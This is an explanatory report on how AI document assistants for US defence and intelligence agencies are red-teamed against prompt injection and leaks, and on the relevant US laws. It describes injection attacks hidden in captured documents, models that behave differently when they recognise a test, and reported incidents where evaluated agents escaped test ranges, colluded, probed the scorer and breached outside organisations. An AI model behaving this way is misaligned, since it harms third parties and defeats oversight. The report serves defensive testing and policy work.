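The assistant might serve one analyst cleared for top secret files and another cleared only for secret ones. The second analyst must not learn anything from the top secret files through the assistant, whether she asks for it, comes across it by accident, or receives it because a captured document contained an instruction to include it.

Computer scientists have a strict definition of success here, called noninterference. Let *L* be the files that the analyst may see, *H* the files above her level, *q* her question and *A* the assistant's answer. The assistant leaks nothing if, for every question and for any two sets of higher files *H* and *H*′,

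P(*A* | *q*, *L*, *H*) = P(*A* | *q*, *L*, *H*′)

In other words, changing the files she can't see never changes the answers she is likely to get.

Testers can test this definition by building two copies of the system and adding a file about an invented secret site to only one of them. They log in to both copies with the lower clearance and ask the same questions many times. They should ask directly, in another language, through requests for a list or a map, and through captured documents with hidden instructions. If one copy says it knows of no such site and the other says it can't discuss the site, the second reply reveals that the site exists. Searching the replies for the exact words of the secret file would miss this leak.

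In the safest design, the database that stores the files checks which ones the current user is allowed to read and gives the model only those. The tests can then focus on ways around the database. An agent might search with its own broad permissions instead of the analyst's, or keep notes from one user's session and use them in another's. Worse, the agency might have trained the model on top secret reports, which puts the secrets in the weights, where the database can't restrict access to them.

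Public research on leaks mostly uses simpler set-ups. At a 2024 contest attached to the SaTML machine learning conference, teams built defences around a model that held a secret, then tried to extract other teams' secrets. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes the more than 137,000 conversations that the organisers published. An agency could organise attackers and defenders in the same way, but protecting one secret from everyone is easier than giving each user access to the right parts of a large archive.

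### The Defense Department's medical exercise

In January 2025, the Defense Department's AI office, CDAO, announced some results from a pilot that included a similar task, summarising notes in the department's own hospitals and clinics. CDAO ran the pilot with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. They compared how three popular language models summarised clinical notes and gave medical advice as a chatbot, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

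The participants produced more than 800 findings, or about four each. Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025) quotes officials as calling them "potential vulnerabilities and biases". Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many attempts the participants made, and the total mixes security weaknesses with bias, which can occur without an attacker. So the number doesn't show that the models were unsafe, or that one was safer than another.

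The choice of participants is probably the most useful part of the pilot. A clinician can tell when a summary has left out an important drug allergy, which a professional hacker may miss. For the same reason, a test of the document assistant needs both intelligence analysts and people who can write an injection. CDAO had also run an exercise with a financial bounty in spring 2024.

The Department of Defense expected its red-teaming pilot to produce benchmark datasets for evaluating later vendors and tools, according to CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025). The datasets could be reused, but a fixed set of attacks quickly becomes outdated.

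### Why one attempt per case misleads

A language model partly chooses its words at random, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 5%, the chance of at least one success is 5% for one attempt and 72% for 25. A team that tried each case once would probably call the attack a minor problem. But an opponent who put the same hidden line on 25 laptops that the agency later obtained would more likely than not succeed at least once. With *p* = 0.5%, 1,000 documents would give the opponent a 99% chance.

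CAISI tested whether attacks could make an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt each, and 80% with 25 attempts.

That increase is much smaller than the formula predicts. If every case had a 57% chance and the attempts were independent, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed in practically every case. Instead, about a fifth of the cases resisted all 25 attempts, so the chance of success must have varied greatly between cases. An average of 5% could likewise mean that every document has a 5% chance of fooling the assistant, or that one document in 20 fools it every time and the rest never do. In the second situation, only 5% of the documents would fool the assistant even after 25 attempts with each.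 Testers can tell the two situations apart only by repeating each case. The owner needs to know which one applies because one dangerous kind of document is easier to look for than a weakness spread over all of them.

The average also doesn't show that some attacks do more harm than others. CAISI found that the agent often downloaded and ran a malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. The elaborate file theft succeeded less often but would do far more damage than a stray email. A report on the document assistant should likewise give a separate rate for each kind of failure.

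Repeated attempts also expose the attacker to detection. Suppose that 5% of attempts succeed and that the assistant or the analyst detects 10% of the failures. An attacker who keeps trying until he succeeds or is detected has only about a 34% chance of success. Testers should therefore record how often failed attacks are detected, which the public evaluations rarely measure.

### Attackers who adapt

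A defence that stops every known attack may detect only attacks that resemble them. An attacker who can try new wordings will search for one that it misses.

In CAISI's experiment, the strongest existing attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for that model, using some test cases to develop the attacks and others to measure their success. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know exactly where the agent will work.

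Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences against which the reported attack success rate was 0%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier public competition whose organisers collected 4,700 attacks across 44 settings and ran them against 19 models. Most of the agents engaged in nearly every type of forbidden behaviour within about 10 to 100 attack queries per type.

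The opponent who writes captured documents has a harder job than these researchers, because he can't see the summaries. But he can practise on a commercial model and hope the attack works on the agency's model too. The agency can make this less reliable by keeping its choice of model and defences secret, but testers would be prudent to assume he has learned both. The red team should get a full copy of the assistant, including its filters, and enough time to change its attacks after each failure.

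Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely only on training a model to resist manipulation, and should also limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from its decisions. The document assistant, for example, could be allowed to read captured files but given no way to send email or open other files, which would prevent most thefts. These limits wouldn't prevent a false summary, because the model must still be able to write summaries. The agency could add a simple keyword search that lists every unit named in a document and warns the analyst when the summary leaves one out.

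### What a large competition found

Dziemian and colleagues drew their results from a competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. The competition lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. The models appeared under false names so that their developers' reputations couldn't affect which ones participants chose to attack.

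| | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 12,000 | about 19,600 |
| Success rate | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

These were the most and least resistant models. The organisers left four trial scenarios out of the final figures. Attacks on Opus 4.5 had a very low success rate, but participants still beat it in more than a third of the scenarios.

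The organisers describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, because participants could see the conversation the agent was working on and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The opponent who leaves documents behind knows much less. However, as with the drone's paint patterns, the average understates how well the best attack works, and it includes beginners' first guesses. When the organisers reran a sample of successful attacks, those that had beaten the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. The opponent needs only one such attack, so the 0.5% rate greatly understates the risk for planning purposes.

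Attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Attackers and red teams should therefore practise on the most resistant model they can afford. One template, with small changes in wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks exploit shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

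More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its vulnerability was weak (*r* = −0.31) and could easily be due to chance with so few models. A model's developer seemed to matter more than its capability. An agency can't assume that a more capable model will make its assistant more secure, so it has to repeat the test after each upgrade.

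Most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, to make the test fair to models that had none. The one direct comparison suggests that reasoning helps a little. The same attacks succeeded against Moonshot's Kimi K2 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% of the time with it.

Developers have since released newer models. Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. The report lists the American partner as the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", apparently a new name for CAISI. Reflection is also helping to fund a three-week bug bounty on injection attacks against complete commercial agents. This is closer to an operational test, because a product's filters and permissions can stop an attack that would fool the model alone.

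### Comparing Chinese and American models

CAISI has used hijacking tests to compare models from rival countries. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic). Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

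A ratio of 12 could mean 60% against 5% or 1.2% against 0.1%, and an agency would treat those cases very differently. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives absolute rates for one task. DeepSeek's R1 model tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Even 4% is too high for an agent with access to secret files.

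The choice of American models probably widened the gap. All four came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were among the most resistant in Gray Swan's competition. The least resistant model in that competition, which also included Chinese models, was Google's. The evidence supports the conclusion that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but not a general rule that American models are secure and Chinese ones are not. The Commerce Secretary presented the evidence roughly as such a rule when he called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

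CAISI's later work weakens that rule further. In July 2026 it tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on a private benchmark called HijackEval. The agent works in a simulated office, and the attacks arrive through email, calendar entries and documents, so this is the published government test closest to the document assistant. For each combination of malicious task and route, CAISI picked the best of 31 public attacks on one set of cases and measured it on another. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of them hijacked the model.

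CAISI then ran a program that generates attacks and improves them against each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out for more rounds than other models with downloadable weights, but for fewer than the American models available only as a service. A buyer who saw only the earlier results would have concluded that GLM-5.2 was immune. The ranking is tentative because this part of the test covered one malicious task and one attack route, with five runs.

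CAISI also tested the two groups of models under different conditions. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from downloaded weights, but tested the American models as the public gets them, with their developers' extra safeguards on. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between those two options, but less useful to an agency that would run either model on its own network with its own filters, which would have to repeat the test there.

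### The test system that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies want

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a common system to run such tests. The project, called MYSTIC DEPOT (DefenseScoop, 2026), centers on an "evaluation harness", software that connects to any vendor's model, runs it through a set of tasks and scores the results.

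The harness has to compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. Peck, writing for Military Times, quotes the announcement's aim of finding out whether teams of humans and AI get better results "than either humans or AI alone". This matters for security, because an attack on the assistant can also make the analyst worse at her job. Suppose a set of documents contains 20 important facts, and a test gives these results:

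| | Facts found in ordinary documents | Facts found in documents with hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 16 | 16 |
| Assistant alone | 17 | 11 |
| Analyst with assistant | 19 | 13 |

The AI assistant helps the analyst in normal conditions. When its inputs are manipulated, she does worse with it than without it, because she trusts its summaries and no longer reads every original document. A test of the model alone couldn't show this. Majumdar and colleagues also want red teams to look for overreliance.

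The harness must also simulate stress and network failures in exactly repeatable ways. An assistant in a field headquarters may lose its link halfway through a batch of documents and summarise only the part it received. If it also relies on a filter on a distant server, testers would want to know whether it stops or carries on when it can't reach the filter, since an opponent who can jam the link could attack while the filter is unreachable.

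The third requirement is automated red teaming, in which software sends hostile prompts and known attack patterns to the model. Automation makes it easy to repeat each case 25 times and to test every update. But if the software only replays a fixed list, it will have the same weakness as CAISI's public attacks on GLM-5.2. The software would also need to search for new attacks, and people would still have to look for any the search misses.

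Vendors also had to propose ways to create benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top secret work, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. The benchmarks should resist gaming, which presumably means a developer can't raise its score by training on the test. Keeping a benchmark secret helps prevent gaming, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

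Proposals were due on 24 March. The Defense Innovation Unit often makes awards within 60 to 90 days, which would have meant late May to late June if counted from that deadline. No award appears to be public as of early October 2026. The project may be late, or the winner may be working under an unannounced contract.

### Models that recognise a test

All these results apply to real use only if the model behaves there as it did in the test, and it may not if it can tell the two apart. Anthropic trained models with a backdoor tied to the year 2024, which showed that a cue about the situation can switch a model's behaviour. A test can contain many accidental cues, such as invented names, unusually tidy files, or a mailbox with only a dozen messages.

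Suppose the document assistant recognises 80% of test cases as tests and resists every attack in them, but follows the hidden instruction 10% of the time when it thinks the work is real. In the test, attacks will succeed 2% of the time, but the rate in real use will be 10%. More test runs will make the 2% estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

A model can do well on test cases because they look familiar, without any intention to deceive or any recognition that it is being tested. Coding agents were the hardest to hijack in Gray Swan's competition, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the scenarios may have resembled examples from the models' safety training.

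Because the agency owns real captured documents, testers can insert hidden instructions into some of them and mix these with the analyst's ordinary work. They can then compare the results with those from invented documents. If the assistant resists the instructions much better in the invented documents, the agency should distrust the earlier scores. Some models write out their reasoning, which testers can search for remarks about being tested, but a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

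### Agents that left the test environment

Testing an agent can also endanger people outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

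METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. They were apparently reasoning about the test itself, so agents recognising tests is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely cause.

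In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). A malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. By August the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

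These were tests of hacking ability, and an assistant that summarises documents is much less likely to break into anything. But injection tests deliberately tell an agent to steal files and run hostile programs. If the test range has a gap, a successful attack will do real damage, and on an intelligence network it could expose real secrets. A range for such tests needs at least the following:

- **No route out.** Testers should replace outside services with imitations, including the less obvious ones, such as the systems that look up internet addresses or supply software packages.
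- **Separation between agents.** Each run should have its own storage and accounts, so that agents can't leave messages for one another.
- **Nothing worth stealing.** Passwords should work only inside the range, and the "secret" files should be inventions.
- **An outside monitor.** Someone other than the test team should watch the range's traffic from a system that the agents can't reach, and be able to cut the power.
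- **A break-out test first.** A cyber red team should try to escape from the range before any agent runs in it.

Testers can use a complete simulation to measure dangerous behaviour without letting it reach real systems. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way, with the company's cyber safeguards turned off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment by tampering with software those targets relied on (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

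However, an agent in a sealed range is more likely to recognize that it is being tested, because it finds no internet, few other users and passwords that open only imitation services. Real captured documents would make the range more convincing, but they would also be worth stealing. For the document assistant, a reasonable compromise is to test dangerous cases, such as file theft, in a sealed range with invented secrets. The team can test for omissions and false dates on real documents, using a copy of the assistant that has no tools and sends its summaries only to the testers.

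## Who sets the testing standards in the United States?

No single body sets the testing standards. Congress orders the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to have standards, officials in those agencies write them, and contracts apply them to companies. The main recent orders are in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly defence policy law, which Congress enacted on 18 December 2025. Its AI security provisions set many deadlines but no pass mark, so officials decide how often an attack may succeed before a system fails its test.

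### From a statute to a test plan

Suppose Congress wants the document assistant to resist prompt injection. The requirement passes through four layers before anyone runs a test.

| Layer | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The Secretary of Defense must write a policy that addresses prompt injection | The Secretary |
| Department policy | Programme managers must have their language models tested for it | Officials and military staff |
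| Contract clause | The vendor must give testers a full copy of the assistant, including its filters | The vendor that signed |
| Test plan | A red team gets four weeks and repeats each case 25 times | The test team |

A vendor generally doesn't have to follow a department policy unless its contract includes it. Manual 5000.101, for example, binds test organisations but can't make a company hand over a model's weights. The department can reach many vendors at once by changing the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), its rulebook for contracts, which contains standard clauses that contracting officers must use.

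Some documents that look like rules don't bind in the same way. Guidebooks are advisory. The reports that congressional committees attach to their bills can direct officials to provide briefings, and the department usually complies, but those directions are not statute. A presidential memorandum binds the agencies until a president replaces it.

### Section 1512: a security policy for the whole department

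U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction, model tampering, data leakage, supply chain attacks and model serialization attacks, in which an attacker hides harmful code in a model's file so that loading the model runs the code. It must also include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, adopt industry-recognised frameworks, and set training requirements for staff.

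The list of threats doesn't mention evasion, so it fits the document assistant better than the drone. The list only gives examples, and the officials writing the policy could still count evasion as "unauthorized manipulation", which the testing standards must cover. But they could also leave it out if they preferred a narrow policy, because paint on a launcher changes the scene and leaves the drone's software untouched.

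Section 1512 also omits data poisoning, which appears in section 1513. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a guide for members of Congress, lists both data poisoning and a duty to build on existing cybersecurity frameworks under section 1512, although both belong to section 1513. The difference matters to a test planner because section 1512 has a deadline for its policy and section 1513 has none for its framework.

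The Secretary also had to review the department's AI security practices and report to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps, assess the risk from AI software that staff use without permission, and consider whether commercial tools could protect AI systems while they run. The two deadlines are only 76 days apart, so the review can't show much about how well the new policy works.

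### Section 1513: what contractors must protect

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is aimed at companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The Secretary must write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices and then amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action", to make contractors follow them. The framework must cover insiders, poisoned data, tampering, theft and continuous monitoring. It protects assets including weights, source code, training methods, development data and the software used to evaluate whether a system is trustworthy. Protecting the evaluation software is sensible because an opponent who stole it could practise against it.

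The strictest requirements are meant for the most capable models, which foreign intelligence services would most like to steal. Contractors would have to protect these models about as well as the government protects its national security systems, which include classified networks. If this worked, it would make white-box attacks harder for an enemy. But meeting the requirements wouldn't show how a model performs under attack, so a contractor that met them all could still supply a drone that labels painted launchers as buses.

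Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The framework must contain its own timetable, with milestones and measures of progress, so the department in effect chooses its own deadline. The only fixed date was 16 June 2026, for a progress update to Congress. Until the department changes its contracts, section 1513 places no duty on vendors.

### Section 1532: banned foreign models

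According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 1532 prohibits the department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek and its owner High Flyer, and more broadly from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The service's summary gives no deadline for the ban. The Secretary may grant waivers case by case for research, training and evaluation, and for national security work such as counterterrorism. Evaluation waivers are useful to testers, who need to study models that an opponent may be using.

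Unlike the other three provisions, the ban doesn't depend on a new framework, and a buyer can apply most of it by finding out who made a model. However, a model's maker is a rough guide to its security. There may be good reasons to exclude a Chinese model from a military network, including the chance of a backdoor that no detector would find. But given CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, a buyer who replaces a Chinese model with a permitted one can't assume that the replacement is harder to hijack.

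### Section 1533: a team to write a common framework

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) comes closest to creating a testing standard. It requires a "cross-functional team", led by the head of CDAO, to write one assessment framework for AI models across the department. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation and security requirements, and deadlines for renewing or confirming assessments. It must also let the department rely on other agencies' assessments, which could include CAISI's. The team must match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, so a model choosing targets gets more scrutiny than the same model drafting letters.

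The law names the team's members, who are mostly chief information officers, AI officers and officials who buy equipment. They include the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering but not the Pentagon test office, which oversees operational tests. The Secretary can add the office, and probably should, since it otherwise has no guaranteed part in writing the procedures.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, criticise the section for leaving terms such as "governance structures" undefined. They accept that Congress had reason to keep performance thresholds out of the statute, because such thresholds date quickly and are hard to change. They are more worried about the definition of a "major" AI system, the only kind that the department must assess under the framework. A major system must have at least 500 users in the department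 each year, and it must either be connected to an important information system or be one that would do serious harm if compromised. Systems used only for research or testing don't count.

If 60 crews of four fly the army's reconnaissance drone, its recogniser has 240 users and isn't a major system, regardless of how many launchers it misses. A personnel chatbot with 500 users and a connection to a high-impact records system would be one. Counting users makes sense for office software, where harm grows with the number of people affected, but it works badly for weapons and intelligence tools, which a few dozen people may operate. Basumallik and colleagues make a similar point about the most powerful models, which may be available to only a small group.

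The framework also isn't due until June 2027, by which time developers will have released many new models. The department then has only 214 days to finish assessing every major system, which would mean completing about one every two days if it has 100 of them.

### Which deadlines have been met?

Section 1534 of the 2026 act creates a task force on AI "sandboxes", which are isolated computing environments where staff can try out and test models. Section 1535 creates a steering committee of senior officials, which must propose a policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI.

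| Date | What is due | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Steering committee and sandbox task force exist | 1535, 1534 |
| 1 June 2026 | Cross-functional team exists | 1533 |
| 16 June 2026 | AI security policy; update on the contractor framework | 1512; 1513 |
| 1 August 2026 | Task force briefs Congress | 1534 |
| 31 August 2026 | Report on AI security practices | 1512 |
| 1 January 2027 | Department names organisations to lead on each area of AI use | 1533 |
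| 31 January 2027 | Steering committee reports to Congress | 1535 |
| 1 June 2027 | Common assessment framework is complete | 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessments of major systems are complete | 1533 |

By December 2026 the first five dates had passed, and it is unclear whether the department met them. The reports and briefings go to congressional committees, and sections 1512, 1513 and 1533 don't require the department to publish anything, so a lack of public documents is weak evidence of a missed deadline. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the steering committee existed, and they also treated this as weak evidence. Senator Jim Banks had asked in March for a briefing on that committee within 60 days.

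The Secretary must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each step under section 1533. If the cross-functional team started on the last permitted day, the briefing on it was due by 1 July 2026. Contractors have no right to a briefing and may not learn what the framework requires until their contracts change.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

If the army armed the drone and let it choose targets, another rule would apply. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, as well as semi-autonomous ones. It requires realistic developmental and operational tests, which must show that the weapon:

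- works as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who use practicable countermeasures;
- completes an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else breaks it off or asks the operator;
- is robust enough to keep failures, and the harm they do, to a minimum.

If a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it has to go through testing again.

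The first of these requirements effectively calls for an operational security test, though it doesn't use that term. A test against parked vehicles in ordinary paint wouldn't satisfy it, because they don't adapt. But the directive doesn't specify the number of runs, the red team's access to the model or an acceptable failure rate, so two programmes could both claim to comply after very different tests.

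Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before use, unless the Deputy Secretary waives the review for an urgent military need. The 2026 act also requires the department to tell Congress about each waiver.

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive, according to the Arms Control Association article *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It is unclear whether the department has finished the rewrite. The test requirements in any new version deserve particular attention, because removing the words about adaptive adversaries would let a programme meet the directive with tests in which nobody tried to defeat the system.

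### Cyber risk rules and NIST's overlays

The document assistant also needs an authorization to operate, which is granted through the Risk Management Framework in Department of Defense Instruction 8510.01. Staff prepare for the process, then classify the system by the harm a breach would do. They select security controls, which are safeguards such as recording what each user does, from a NIST catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. After staff implement and assess the controls, an official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Staff then monitor the system while it is in use.

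This process works well for the computers around a model. An assessor can check whether the database blocks an analyst without the clearance from opening a top secret file. But an injection test produces a rate, such as two successes in 400 runs, and the official can't use the catalogue to judge whether 0.5% is acceptable. An assessor might record only that the assistant has an input filter, even if attackers can easily beat the assistant.

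Frequent updates are another difficulty, because an authorization applies to a system as it was when staff assessed it. In September 2025 the department announced a successor process, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, with more automation and continuous monitoring, which should make it easier to keep up with new model versions. Section 1521 of the 2026 act adds mandatory timelines for officials who authorize cloud-hosted software, according to the Congressional Research Service. A deadline can prevent needless waiting, but an official who has to decide in four weeks will do so without the results of a red-team test that takes six.

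NIST has been trying to adapt its catalogue through overlays, which are sets of controls selected for one type of system, with instructions for applying them. In August 2025 it proposed AI overlays for five cases: generative AI such as assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. For the document assistant, an overlay might turn a general control on checking inputs into an instruction to treat every captured document as hostile.

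NIST's overlays don't automatically apply to classified military networks. An interagency body, the Committee on National Security Systems, sets the rules for those networks and adapts NIST's catalogue for them. An AI overlay would bind a programme on those networks only if the committee or the department adopted it. Adoption seems fairly likely for contractors, because section 1513 requires the Secretary to draw on NIST's Special Publication 800 series as far as feasible.

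### Rules for intelligence agencies

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security, together with a presidential memorandum. The framework applied to intelligence agencies as well as the military. It prohibited some uses of AI and classed others as "high-impact". For high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, have people outside the development team evaluate it, and keep monitoring it.

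The present status of the 2024 framework is uncertain. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum and ordered a review of actions taken under that order. In June 2026, he gave the agencies new orders on AI in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. A tester at an intelligence agency would be unwise to rely on the 2024 framework without checking that the agency's current rules still include the same duties.

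Intelligence Community Directive 503, an older policy from the Director of National Intelligence, covers the authorization of computer systems. Officials in each agency accept the risk of their own systems and are supposed to use one another's assessments. Like the Defense Department's process, the directive was designed for ordinary software.

The intelligence provisions of the fiscal 2026 act add four duties, which the Congressional Research Service summarises:

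- **Section 6601** tells the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.
- **Section 6602** tells the agencies' information and AI chiefs to find systems that one agency uses and others could reuse, and to adopt policies and contract terms that allow it.
- **Section 6603** calls for policies on testing standards for common uses of AI, and deals with publicly available models in classified settings.
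- **Section 6604** tells the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines that require agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems.

Section 6603 matters most for testing. It lists performance, efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness and trustworthiness, but not resistance to attack, though an agency could reasonably treat that as part of trustworthiness or safety. Section 6601 concerns attackers, but mainly those who steal or sabotage a model. The opponent who leaves a hidden instruction on a captured laptop does neither, so both sets of rules could omit the document assistant's main threat unless someone deliberately includes it.

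### What the fiscal 2027 bill would add

The next defence act could fill some of these gaps, but Congress had not settled its final text by early December 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to start debate on its own version. In late November, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) lists the size of the defence budget as the hardest dispute, followed by possible military action against Iran. If the present Congress ends without passing the act, the next one will have to start with a new bill.

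The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft from May, shows what the House was considering, though members could amend it later. Its sections 1512 and 1513 cover different subjects from the sections with those numbers in the 2026 act, so the two are easy to confuse.

Its section 1501 would create a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Incidents would include near misses and cases where AI caused unintended harm, operated outside its approved limits or seriously degraded a mission. Staff and contractors could report in good faith without punishment. The programme would also cover weaknesses found in testing, so if a red team fooled the drone in 24 of 30 runs, other programmes with a similar recogniser might hear about it. MeriTalk, a technology news site, confirms that the programme was still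 in the bill when the committee approved it in June.

For the most serious cases, the draft requires a written plan and confirmation that any fixes "have been implemented" before use of the system continues. It doesn't expressly require evidence that the fixes work, even though retraining a model against one paint pattern may leave it vulnerable to others. Negotiators could close this gap by requiring a red team to attack the system again after the fixes.

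Section 1512 of the draft would require CDAO to set up a framework for deploying new AI models on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The framework would have to include adversarial testing and comply with existing test rules. Thirty days is short, since Gray Swan's competition alone took three weeks and testers also need time to design attacks for each model. The 30 days is only an objective, so the department could miss it without breaking the law, but CDAO would have to report its progress to Congress every year. CDAO would also have to measure how long evaluation and deployment take, but it wouldn't have to measure how many weaknesses the tests missed.

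The draft's section 1513 would require the department to revise Directive 3000.09 within a year. It would extend the department's policies to AI that recommends or influences the use of force, including software that helps develop targets. Those policies might then cover the document assistant if its summaries were used to compile target lists.

The Senate committee's version is more detailed. Liang reports that it would write the directive's review process into law, make the Pentagon test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, and create a repository for failures and near misses. A law would be harder to weaken than a directive, which the department can rewrite without Congress. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the same contrast across the two bills' innovation provisions, where the House tends to favour industry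 and the Senate is sometimes more rigid.

### S. 5601: reports from the largest AI contractors

A separate Senate bill, S. 5601, would make large AI contractors tell the department about their security. Its sponsors are Senators Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. It would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, and the Secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

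Companies would have to disclose who can access their models' weights, any theft or sabotage, and cases where a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being prompted. Every 90 days, they would have to confirm that the information was still accurate. They would have to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, to the department within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious weakness or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days of finding that the issue is material.

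Both limits depend on when a company notices a problem. OpenAI took until 20 July 2026 to work out that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. If such an event had counted as a national security incident, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July, ten days after the break-in ended. The seven-day limit allows more delay. A company that spent six weeks deciding whether a weakness was material could report it seven weeks after finding it and still comply, unless the regulations also limited the time for making that decision.

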